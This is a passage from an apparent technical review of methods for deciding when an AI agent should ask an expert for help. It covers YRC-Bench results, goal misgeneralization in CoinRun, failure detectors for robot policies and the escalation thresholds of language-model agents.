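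Even when the weakened novice and the full novice are doing equally badly, their scores may be on different scales, because longer training usually makes a policy put more probability on its preferred action. When in trouble, the weakened novice might give its best action a probability of 0.5, while the full novice gives 0.8. With a threshold of 0.62, the first would ask for help and the second wouldn't. The method reuses the number 0.62, not the percentile it came from. A developer with some recordings of the novice working alone in the new conditions could instead set the threshold at the 20th percentile of those scores. The novice would then ask about as often as it did in the rehearsal, though not necessarily at the right steps.

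The weakened novice also has to be weak by the right amount. Ideally, it would earn as much on the training tasks as the real novice earns on the test tasks. Matching the two exactly in many environments took too much computing, so in the February 2025 version Danesh and colleagues accepted any weakened novice that met two conditions:

- It earned at most five times what the real novice earned on the test tasks.
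- It earned at most half of what the full novice earned on the training tasks.

These conditions are loose. Suppose a novice earns 10 in training. If it earns only 2 on the test tasks, a weakened novice that earns 5 meets both conditions even though it is two and a half times as good as the agent it represents, so the rehearsal understates how much help is worth. If the novice earns 8 on the test tasks, the weakened novice must still earn no more than 5. A real expert that earns 10 can add only about 2 points, but help appears to add at least 5 in the rehearsal, so the agent will probably ask too often. Neither condition sets a minimum, so a weakened novice that always fails would also meet them.

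Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't meet the conditions, and noticed that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of them. In most of the 19 remaining environments, using the real expert and test tasks to choose the policy brought little improvement. This is encouraging, but these environments were selected because the rehearsal resembled the test.

To check the match, a developer needs to know how well the novice does on the test tasks, and in YRC-0 the developer isn't supposed to have that information. Danesh and colleagues consider its availability a minimal and reasonable assumption, arguing that nobody can predict performance in new conditions without some idea of how different they are. A rough figure may be enough. If a robot makes 25 unaided trips in a new city and completes five, its true success rate is probably between 10% and 40%, so the weakened novice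 should fail most of the time. But those trips put an unaided robot on unfamiliar streets, a risk the developer may have wanted to avoid by training without an expert. For a robot that could hurt someone, a simulator of the new city or a supervised trial would be safer, though a supervised trial needs a person on duty.

The full novice is also an imperfect stand-in for the expert, because it comes from the same training algorithm as the weakened novice and probably does the task in a similar way. When the full novice hands back control, the weakened one is likely to be somewhere familiar. A human operator might return control somewhere the robot would never have gone alone, such as the courtyard in the earlier example. The rehearsal contains no such handovers, so a policy chosen during rehearsal may take control back too early.

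## How well do agents trained without an expert perform?

Most of the evidence comes from YRC-Bench, the benchmark built for this problem. In the final version of their study, Danesh and colleagues used 19 environments to compare ten methods of deciding when to ask for help. Choosing a policy by rehearsing with a weakened novice usually beat the methods that skip this step. But no single method was reliably good, and there was often a lot of room for improvement.

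### Small rooms, video games and a robot arm

The environments come from three existing suites. MiniGrid is a set of small grid worlds, including puzzles where the agent must find a key and open a door. Procgen is a set of video games that generate their own levels. In CLIPort, a simulated robot arm follows written instructions to move objects around a table.

All three suites make it easy to train an agent on one kind of task and test it on another. MiniGrid's door-and-key puzzle comes in several sizes, so an agent can learn it in a small room and then face a larger one. Procgen's games have easy and hard settings. CLIPort has versions of its tasks with new colours, so a robot that has learned to put blocks in bowls may have to do it with colours it never handled in training.

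Danesh and colleagues used policies trained for the test tasks, rather than people, as the experts, which makes a study of this size affordable. Testing one policy on 1,600 tasks at each of the six penalties for asking for help takes 9,600 episodes. If a person paid $50 an hour answered one 30-second question per episode, testing one policy would take 80 hours of that person's time and cost $4,000. Testing one policy per method in every environment would cost $760,000.

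The novices did badly on the test tasks. The table shows their average return in each suite, on a scale where the expert earns 100. The last column is calculated from the reward formula, which gives the agent 100 × (1 − α) if the expert does the whole task, where α is the penalty for using help.

| Suite | Novice alone | Using the expert throughout beats never asking if α is below |
|---|---|---|
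| MiniGrid | about 23 | 0.77 |
| Procgen | about 32 | 0.68 |
| CLIPort | about 45 | 0.55 |

Handing everything to the expert scores 50 when averaged over all prices from 0 to 1, which is more than the average novice scores alone in any of the suites. A method that improves on the novice may therefore still do worse than letting the expert do everything. Selective asking has to add the most in MiniGrid, where the novice contributes least.

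### No method wins often

None of the ten methods was the best in more than three environments. If each environment had one winner, at least seven methods won at least once. A developer therefore can't assume that the best method in the benchmark will be the best for a new robot or game. The developer could use the rehearsal to help choose a method, since it can be used to compare methods as well as thresholds.

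Methods that use the rehearsal won in 14 of the 19 environments. The significance of this depends on how many of the ten methods use it. If seven did, and all ten were equally good, those seven would win about 13 environments by chance. The result is therefore better evidence that the rehearsal does no harm than that it helps much.

Asking for help at random sometimes beat using confidence scores to decide when to ask. This may be because random asking rarely leaves a novice without help for long. If an agent asks at random on 20% of steps, the chance that it goes 20 steps without help is only about 1%. A novice walking back and forth in a maze might never ask under a confidence threshold, but with random asking it will soon get a step from the expert, which may be enough to break the loop.

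The benchmark's reward formula also favors random asking, because it penalizes expert steps but not switches of control. If an agent asks at random on 20% of steps, control switches between it and the expert about 16 times in a 50-step episode. With duo-ai's optional switching penalty, random asking would probably do much worse.

Deep SVDD, which detects unfamiliar states, tied with the simpler scores in most environments. A developer with limited time should probably try the simpler scores first, since they don't require a second network.

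Small differences between methods could also be luck. If two policies have the same true success rate of 50% and each is run on 256 episodes, the sample size behind the benchmark's error bars, their measured success rates will typically differ by about four percentage points. Averaging over six prices reduces this to about two points. The error bars also reflect only chance variation in the test episodes. A second novice, trained in the same way from a different random start, might be confident in different places, and a different method might work best with it.

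### How much better could they do?

To see how much the methods could improve, Danesh and colleagues compared them with *oracle coordination policies*, which are networks trained on the test tasks with the real expert. They trained these networks with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning method. DuoAI uses the same kind of policy to estimate the best possible performance.

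On the CLIPort tasks, the methods trained without an expert fell clearly short of the oracle. In three environments, simple methods came close to the oracle. This could mean that a simple rule is nearly optimal there, or that PPO didn't find the best policy. PPO can get stuck on a mediocre policy even with the right expert and the right tasks, so the room for improvement may be larger than the measured gap.

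A method could fall short of the oracle because it had no good policies to choose from or because it chose badly. To tell these apart, Danesh and colleagues divided each method into a *proposer*, which supplies candidate policies, and a *validator*, which picks one. For a confidence score, the proposer supplies 11 thresholds and the validator is the rehearsal. They replaced one part at a time with a better one and measured the improvement.

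A perfect validator, which always picks the best candidate available, added little. A richer set of candidates improved the results substantially in about 10 of the 19 environments, though the count is approximate because some of the error bars overlap. The Procgen game Plunder was an exception to the general pattern.

Suppose the 11 thresholds get between 30 and 44 points on the test tasks, the rehearsal picks one that gets 43, and the oracle gets 60. A perfect validator would gain one point, and no threshold on the underlying score could gain the other 16. The developer should therefore look for better candidates rather than change the rehearsal.

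A single threshold is a limited rule. Suppose a robot's confidence is 0.55 when it chooses between two safe ways round a van, and 0.70 when it approaches a dangerous crossing. Any threshold high enough to make it ask for help at the crossing also makes it ask at the van. A neural network that takes the whole state as input could learn to ask only at the crossing. It could also learn to leave the expert in control until the robot is well past the crossing, whereas a threshold returns control as soon as the robot's confidence rises above it.

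However, a developer can't tell from the diagnosis how to find better candidates without an expert. The oracle shows that good policies exist, but PPO found them by training with the real expert on the test tasks. A developer could train a network in the rehearsal instead, but a network has many more ways than a threshold to exploit the differences between the rehearsal and real use. For example, it might learn to recognise mistakes that only the weakened novice makes. The rehearsal was good enough to choose among a few simple rules, but it might be much less reliable for training complicated ones.

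### The computing bill

The experiments took about 1,347 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). One passage in the paper gives the unit as hours, but the detailed table gives days. The oracle policies account for about 1,088 GPU-days, or 81% of the total. Danesh and colleagues call the oracle "cheap to run" in the February 2025 version of their paper, which is true only compared with hiring people.

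Everything else took about 259 GPU-days, or 14 per environment. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $650 per environment for all ten methods, compared with $41,700 to train one policy with a live expert in the earlier example. A developer would need only one or two of the methods and could skip the oracle, which exists to measure progress. But larger novices would raise the computing cost. A language model that takes a second per step would need about 39 hours to run 11 candidate thresholds for 256 episodes of 50 steps each, running one episode at a time.

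When Danesh and colleagues write that YRC-0 encourages "low-cost, robust approaches", "low-cost" refers mainly to the expert's time. Such methods replace that time with computing, which is usually a good trade when the expert is a doctor. It may be a poor one when the expert is an API that could answer the questions for less than the price of the computing.

### The comparison that is missing

The word "robust" is harder to justify. It describes what Danesh and colleagues hope such methods will achieve, but their experiments don't test whether training without an expert makes an agent more robust than training with one. The study has no comparison agent that trained with a live expert on the same training tasks.

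| | Trained on the training tasks | Trained on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **No expert in training** | The methods in the benchmark | Outside YRC-0 |
| **Expert in training** | Missing | The oracle |

Unlike the other methods, the oracle trains with the expert and on the test tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show how much each advantage contributes. Most of the gap may come from training on the test tasks, in which case hiring an expert for training would achieve little. But if the expert matters more, a modest number of live questions might close much of the gap.

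Training without an expert could plausibly help or hurt. A policy trained this way can't come to rely on one expert's strengths, so a change of expert should affect it less, but it also can't learn to avoid an expert's weaknesses. If the operators are excellent at crossings and very poor in car parks, a policy trained with them could learn to ask for help only at crossings.

A fair test would train two policies by rehearsal with the same weakened novice, tasks and number of steps. One would have the full novice as its expert and the other would have the real expert, which would also need to be good at the training tasks. Both policies would then attempt the test tasks, first with the real expert and then with a different one. If performance dropped less for the policy trained without the real expert when the expert changed, that would be evidence of robustness. Simply adding an expert to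 the ordinary training tasks wouldn't be a fair comparison, because the policy would learn never to ask for help and almost anything would beat it.

### Later experiments

No later paper appears to have reported results on YRC-Bench, so the findings come from one team's experiments. The closest thing to a follow-up is the duo-ai package, whose documentation still describes "extreme communication efficiency" as an open challenge. Two studies from 2026 tested similar agents outside YRC-Bench, but both used the expert to decide when the agent should ask.

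Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, trained an agent to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. It earned 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. When unsure of its next move, the agent consulted a language model, which was given the agent's suggested move and could overrule it. To measure its uncertainty, the agent ran its network 100 times at each step, each time with a random fifth of the units switched off. It then added how much the 100 answers disagreed to how undecided each answer was on average. The sum equals the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so this is the earlier entropy score applied to a more careful estimate.

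On new maps of the same size as the training maps, help made no useful difference. On the largest of these maps, the agent averaged 0.79 alone, and no language model raised its score. One model with 3 billion parameters lowered it to 0.71, though over 100 episodes a drop of that size could be due to chance. On transfer tasks, which used maps of a different size, the agent and a language model together reached 0.95. The language models weren't experts in the usual sense, because they scored almost nothing on the test maps when they had to do the whole task, but apparently such an adviser can still be useful at the right moment.

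Monteiro and colleagues used an automated search to find the best threshold for each adviser model, and it depended heavily on the adviser. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave unreliable advice, and the agent did best when it asked them only if its uncertainty was above 0.9. With four possible moves, an agent has roughly that uncertainty when it gives one move a 72% probability and splits the rest evenly. With the largest model, which had 72 billion parameters, the best threshold on one map size was only 0.12. The agent then asked unless it was about 98% sure of a move, which meant asking at nearly every step, and it still averaged 0.89.

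An agent in YRC-0 can't adjust its threshold in this way, because it doesn't know which adviser it will get. Choosing a threshold by rehearsal means assuming that the real expert will help the full novice about as much as the full novice helped the weakened one. If the adviser is unreliable, the agent will ask too often and follow bad advice.

The other study, *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026), used far more expert information. Its system, R2-VLA, controls a simulated robot arm and looks up relevant demonstrations as it works. A small added network is trained on recorded expert actions to predict how far the robot's next action will be from the expert's. If the predicted difference is too large, the robot requests help.

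This learned score beat random asking when the robot asked for help equally often under both methods. With a model called MiniVLA, the robot succeeded in 62.8% of tasks using the score and 54.9% using random asking. With another model, OpenVLA, the figures were 68.6% and 60.3%. The tasks and robots differ from those in YRC-Bench, so the results don't prove that the expert's records made the difference. But they show that a score learned directly from the expert's actions can beat random asking.

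R2-VLA also needs an expert available while the developer chooses the threshold. The developer runs each candidate threshold on tasks like those the robot will face, with the expert answering whenever the robot asks. A threshold passes if the robot fails so rarely that luck is an unlikely explanation. Suppose the developer tries ten thresholds on 100 tasks each and wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is no higher than 20%. A threshold then passes only if the robot fails nine tasks or fewer, because testing ten thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the robot asked ten questions per task, the expert would have to answer 10,000 questions over the 1,000 runs. At 30 seconds per answer and $50 an hour, that would cost about $4,200.

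## Why do agents fail to notice that they need help?

Before YRC-Bench, several of the same researchers had found that asking for help at random worked surprisingly well. They examined a single video game closely enough to see why using the agent's own scores worked no better.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a Procgen game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. In ordinary levels the coin is always at the far right, so running right earns the same reward as going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin in the test levels and found that the agent had learned to run right. It still handled the obstacles competently, but often missed the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is *goal misgeneralization*, where an agent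 pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Such an agent can still pick up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking for help would fix this. The researchers trained a novice on ordinary levels and an expert on levels with the coin in random places, then ran the pair on 1,000 test levels. The novice could ask the expert for one action at a time. To decide when it should ask, the researchers tried five scores based on its action probabilities: the highest probability, the highest logit, the entropy, and the probability and logit of the action it chose. The novice picks actions at random in proportion to their probabilities,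 so the chosen action isn't always the most probable one. There was no penalty for asking, but the researchers compared methods at equal rates of asking.

All five scores beat never asking, even when the novice asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But an early sign of a problem was that moving the coin hardly changed how often the novice's confidence was low. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds for asking at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile made the novice ask on about 20% of steps in the test levels too, and the other percentiles also matched the rate of asking.

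They also tried two Deep SVDD detectors, which look for unfamiliar states. One used the raw image and barely beat the five scores, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. The other used the novice's internal features and did clearly better. But asking for help at random beat all five scores by a significant margin and did about as well as the detectors.

### Asking at the far wall

Trinh and colleagues examined individual runs and found that the novice asked for help mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. This fits its training, in which it had always run right and an ordinary level ended when it reached the coin by the wall. It was used to running right through the middle of a level but had no experience of being stuck at the wall.

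An agent can therefore ask often and still ask too late. Suppose the novice takes 100 steps to cross a level, then spends 25 steps at the wall and asks for help on each of those 25. It has asked on 20% of its steps but got no help before reaching the wall. A novice that asked at random on 20% of its steps would have received about 20 expert actions by that point, any of which might have steered it towards the coin.

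One step of help may also be too little to undo the mistake. If the expert moves the character one step left, the novice is back in a familiar situation, so its confidence may recover and it may run back to the wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer periods of help as future work.

To find out how much better the novice could do, they trained two oracle coordination policies on the test levels with the expert. Both did far better than random asking, and even beat the expert playing alone. But they asked at different times:

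| What the oracle policy received | Asked when the coin was visible | Asked when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| The raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The novice's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received the raw image used the coin as its cue for asking for help. The policy that received the internal features seemed to ignore the coin and asked near ledges, where the expert could choose between jumping and walking on. This worked well because many coins in the test levels were on ledges.

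Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's features didn't represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, since the oracle policy might have failed to use information about the coin that the features contained. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen.

A missing coin also can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle policy did very well with the same features. They contained enough information for a policy to ask at useful moments. But ledges are an ordinary part of the game, so a detector of unusual states would not be expected to flag them. The oracle policy practised with the expert on the test levels and learned that help is useful at ledges.

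The wider benchmark supports the CoinRun result. Danesh and colleagues found that, in 15 of 19 environments, oracle policies did better with raw observations than with only the novice's internal information. They suggest that an agent trained only to work alone doesn't acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty.

### What confidence and distance measure

A classifier's probabilities show only how likely it rates each label it knows relative to the others. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs. The network may label an aeroplane "cat" with high confidence if the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, and it can give a blurred cat low confidence even though cats are a familiar class. An agent's action probabilities have the same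 weakness, so a CoinRun novice can give "right" as high a probability after passing the coin as before.

Measuring how far an input is from the training examples avoids this problem only if the network's features record what has changed. Training does little to preserve details that don't affect the network's reward or labels. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. A distance-based detector scored 0.537 on AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one.

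Even if the features do record the change, the other features can drown it out. A common measure, the *Mahalanobis distance*, counts each deviation in units of that feature's normal spread. For independent features it is

d² = ((x_1 − μ_1)/σ_1)² + ((x_2 − μ_2)/σ_2)² + …

where μ_i is the average of feature i in training and σ_i is its standard deviation. Suppose there are 500 such features, all normally distributed, and a coin in the wrong place moves one of them by four standard deviations. By itself, that feature would be an obvious alarm, since ordinary variation goes that far only about once in 16,000 times. But d² averages 500 in familiar states and typically varies by about 32, and the coin adds only 16.

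A developer who knew which features mattered could ignore the rest. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most informative directions raised the detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse on others, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

### Strange states that do no harm

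An agent that perfectly detected unfamiliar states and asked for help in all of them would still sometimes ask when it didn't need to. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) points out that unfamiliar observations don't always make a robot fail. For example, a delivery robot trained on grey pavements might classify every street in a city with red pavements as unfamiliar but still drive well.

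*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested failure detectors on real robots. One robot had trained to wipe up spills with white and grey towels, and was then given a green one. When the alarm threshold was set using only successful runs in familiar conditions, most detectors did worse in changed conditions like this one, and sometimes flagged nearly every successful run as a failure. Some of those alarms may have been reasonable, because the successful runs were often slow or jerky. Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a developer can't collect those runs before the robot encounters the conditions.

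The expert's help can also cause false alarms, because it can leave the novice somewhere unfamiliar. In the earlier courtyard example, an anomaly detector may immediately trigger another request for the operator, even if the robot could easily drive out. A confidence score could cause the opposite mistake by staying high while the robot drives in the wrong direction, so the robot doesn't request help when it needs it.

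### Comparing two policies

One proposed remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The agent asks for help when they disagree. In a robot study, *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a second policy on the same 1,437 demonstrations as the first. It explains that entropy computed from one policy mainly reflects the spread of that policy's own predictions. Much of that spread comes from situations with more than one good action, like the two safe ways round the parked van. Disagreement between policies is meant to show where the training data left the right action uncertain.

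Ensembles need no failure examples. A robot that learns by imitation can train every policy in the ensemble on the same expert demonstrations, and a reinforcement learning agent needs only another training run for each policy. But Li and colleagues argue that ensembles don't solve the underlying problem. One possible reason is that the networks can all make the same mistake. In CoinRun, every network trained on ordinary levels gets full reward for running right, so they could all run past the coin without disagreeing. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison because ensembles take a lot of computing and a method that needs less had outperformed them in earlier work.

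### Learning what failure looks like

Most of the recent progress has come from robots controlled by *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Some detectors for these robots learn to recognise failure itself rather than anything unfamiliar. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the robot model's internal features, using runs labelled as successes or failures. When the robot was failing, its features moved into the same region across different tasks. The paper calls this region a "failure zone", and because tasks share it, the detector may recognise failure on a task it has never seen.

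Labelling a whole run as a failure is crude because the label also covers the parts the robot did well, such as picking up a carrot before dropping it beside the bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead requires only that the most suspicious moment of a failed run score higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. A second rule encourages scores to stay high after the failure begins. With a robot model called OpenVLA, the detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) of 83.4% on tasks it hadn't trained on, compared with 77.5% for the better version of SAFE. Scores based on the robot's own action probabilities got 49–53%, about the same as guessing. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 67.0% on familiar tasks to 51.3% on new ones.

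Failures are expensive to collect on a real robot, so other detectors learn only from successes. Xu and colleagues model what the robot observes in successful demonstrations and flag new observations that don't fit. With the best of their scores in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on whether the robot keeps changing its plan. The robot predicts several movements, carries out some of them and then predicts again, so the detector can compare the old and new plans where they overlap. Persistent disagreement suggests trouble. The detector needs no examples of failure, but it does need the demonstrations used to fine-tune the robot. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss failures in which the robot acts confidently and consistently,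 for example by ignoring an instruction. A CoinRun novice that runs steadily past the coin would fail in this way.

*Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses successful demonstrations to estimate how much of a task is left. The probe is a weighted sum of the robot model's internal features, trained to output 1 at the start of a demonstration and 0 at the end. If successful runs average 100 steps, a robot at step 60 should have 0.4 of the task left. If the probe reads 0.7, the robot is behind by 0.3, and an alarm sounds if this gap exceeds a threshold.

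Bhardwaj and colleagues compared this probe with other detectors on six simulated tasks. The numbers here are AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones:

| What the detector looks for | Trained on all six tasks | Tested on tasks left out of its training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Unfamiliar internal features (a method from Xu and colleagues) | 0.904 | 0.634 |
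| Failure (SAFE's simpler version) | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Lack of progress | 0.909 | 0.900 |

All four detectors work well on familiar tasks, but only those for failure and lack of progress also work well on new ones. These tasks were new only to the detectors. The robot had trained on demonstrations of them, so its internal features were probably well suited to them. The CoinRun novice had no such training, and it might seem to be making excellent progress until it hit the wall.

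Results on individual tasks can also be unstable. When a real robot arm poured coffee beans, the probe scored 0.26 if it had trained on that task, which is much worse than guessing, and 0.84 if it hadn't. Each task had only 20 test runs.

### How soon the alarm comes

AUROC for a whole run gives full credit for an alarm in the last second. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also measured how many failures each detector had caught by different points in the run, with a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of successful runs:

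| Detector | By 25% of the run | By 50% | By 75% | By the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

The detector that catches the most failures by the end of a run catches the fewest by the halfway point. Some of the failures hadn't happened yet at the earlier points, so a late alarm doesn't always mean the detector was slow. But in two of the real-robot examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper. An operator can still restart a frozen robot, but can do little about a fragile object that has already fallen.

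The best response also depends on why the robot needs help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses a vision-language model to evaluate the predicted outcomes of several possible actions. The system then chooses between acting, asking the user and requesting retraining. Asking helps if it's unclear which cup the user wants, but not if the robot can't pick up either one. The system sets its thresholds by conformal prediction, which needs calibration examples but not a live expert during training.

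### What a developer would need

The methods differ in the data they require beyond the robot or agent itself:

| Method | Failure examples | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | No | Demonstrations, if the agent learns by imitation |
| Xu and colleagues | No | Demonstrations, plus the robot's own successful runs to set the threshold |
| Seligmann and colleagues | No | The demonstrations used for fine-tuning |
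| Bhardwaj and colleagues | No | Successful demonstrations |
| SAFE; Park and colleagues | Yes, labelled by outcome | None for the detector |

A developer in YRC-0 has no demonstrations from the expert, but might be able to use the novice's own successful runs on the training tasks instead, and collect failures from a weakened novice. A simulator can label the outcomes automatically. However, the weakened novice's failures would mostly be falls and collisions. It could never run past a coin and reach the wall, because the coin is at the wall in every training level.

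Richer features could help with that. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the vision-language model their robot model was built from. It scored 0.88 at detecting failures, compared with 0.93 for the robot model, which had also learned to predict actions. The vision-language model had never controlled a robot but still contained a lot of useful information, probably because it had learned from a wide range of images and text. Training a novice from scratch on one reward does much less to make it represent anything else. Broad training is no guarantee, though, since Li and colleagues found that confidence and distance were still not reliable signs of unfamiliar input with larger models and more data.

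For CoinRun, changing the novice's training levels probably works better than any of these detectors would. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere in the level. This method needs neither failures nor expert data, but the developer has to think of moving the coin.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) automates part of the choice by favouring levels where the agent has high *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score. If an agent that runs right misses a coin in the middle, its regret is 10 points, so training concentrates on such levels. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores wouldn't work as well, because it could favour levels where the coin is out of reach. The method can't add kinds of level that the generator never produces,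 so if the generator always puts the coin on the right, the agent will still learn to run right.

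## Do language-model agents know when to ask?

Developers can teach a CoinRun agent what matters only by changing its levels or rewards. They can tell a language model in a sentence that a mistake is four times as bad as a question, and the model can reason in words about its chances of success before deciding whether to ask. It can also consult a stronger model, which offers more skill, or a person, who may know things no model could work out, such as which of two conflicting requirements the client wants.

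### The price each model assumes

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose threshold rule appeared earlier, tested eight models from four families. None was a leading model in late 2026. The main tasks came from records of human decisions: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

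Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case with a hint about how predictable such cases are, and made a prediction. One hint said that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 had got their loans. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared hints with different percentages to estimate the accuracy at which each model passes half its cases to a person. They call this the model's *implicit threshold*. The last column, calculated from their rule, gives the price ratio at which that threshold would be right.

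| Model | Implicit threshold | Right if an error costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 times as much as asking |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 times |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 times |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio |

A threshold over 100% means that the model would usually ask even if the hint guaranteed that it was right. Nobody had told the models the penalty for asking, so none of these thresholds is wrong. But a developer who switches models also changes the assumed penalty, which can't be predicted from the model's size. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model is much less cautious than the smaller one.

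To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint. If a model then asked as often as it had with 90% hints, they took its estimate to be about 90%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Averages can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but for particular types of case it was anywhere from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

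The researchers then told two models that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for asking, which makes the best threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and asking, with the hint present throughout.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No price, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Price stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
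| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen gained almost nothing from the price alone or from reasoning alone. When it reasoned without a price, its predictions became more accurate, but it asked for help less often. GPT-5-mini could use the price even at its lowest reasoning setting, perhaps because that setting doesn't turn reasoning off completely. But when it had the accuracy and the price and could reason at length, it still chose wrongly about one time in eight.

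### Teaching the arithmetic

Choosing correctly here takes one multiplication, so DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to write it out. The model takes the accuracy from the hint, multiplies the error rate by the ratio of the penalty for an error to the penalty for asking, and checks whether acting would carry a larger penalty on average than asking one question. The training examples covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with errors penalized 2 to 50 times as heavily as asking. A program can fill in these steps from the hint, so nobody has to answer the model's questions during training.

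The trained model made the right choice in 100% of tests on films, which it had never trained on. It also scored 100% on the other three datasets, except on hotel bookings with costs in dollars, where it scored 98.3%.

Without the hint, the trained model's score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans, even though it had trained on both. It still followed the template, but it made up a figure for its accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. These scores overstate how well the model can estimate its own accuracy. The test uses six price ratios, with thresholds of 50%, 75%, 87.5%, 90%, 95% and 98%. A program that assumed 80% accuracy for every case would score 83% on cases where the true figure was 70%, because it would choose wrongly only at the 75% threshold. At that threshold, the trained model was right only 48–68% of the time.

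The model had therefore learned to use an accuracy figure to calculate whether to escalate, but not to recognize when it was likely to be wrong. A developer with a reliable accuracy figure could do the same calculation in one line of code. The training is more useful when the model has to find the figure in ordinary text. It also depends on records of past human decisions, because the hints came from simple statistical models of those decisions.

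### Handing over in the middle of an answer

A better estimate may come from the model's own output as it writes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats handing over to a stronger model as an optimal-stopping problem, in which each further step uses resources but also provides evidence about whether to continue.

Suppose an answer takes T steps. After step t, let B_t be the estimated chance that the small model's finished answer will be right, and let q be the stronger model's chance. Each further step by the small model costs κ, a handover costs γ and a wrong answer costs L. Handing over now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L, while finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − B_t)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when

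B_t < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

This reduces to the earlier threshold rule at the last step if the expert is always right. In Shaikh's simulation, q is 0.9, γ is 0.15, L is 1, κ is 0.002 and T is 40, so the threshold is 0.83 at the first step and 0.75 at the last.

This simple rule leaves out a third option, which is to write a little more and decide later. The small model in the simulation is right 60% of the time, so it starts well below 0.83, and the rule hands over 62% of tasks after a single step. The optimal rule is calculated backwards from the last step, comparing a handover at each step with writing one more step and then making the best decision. Because a step costs so little, the optimal threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then jumps to 0.75. The optimal rule hands over 40% of tasks and gets 96.0% right, compared with 68% and 93.4% for the simple rule.

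Shaikh proves that the best policy always has this form, with one threshold per step. The proof assumes that the evidence at each step is independent of the evidence at other steps, given whether the answer will be right. Real text doesn't meet this assumption. Another result bounds the cost of poor estimates. With the simple rule's threshold, the average extra cost of a decision is at most L times the average error in B_t. If a wrong answer costs $10 and the estimate is off by an average of ten percentage points, poor estimates add at most $1 per decision on average.

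The worst errors are wrong answers that look good. In the simulation, when 30% of failures gave the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also handed over less often because those failures looked safe.

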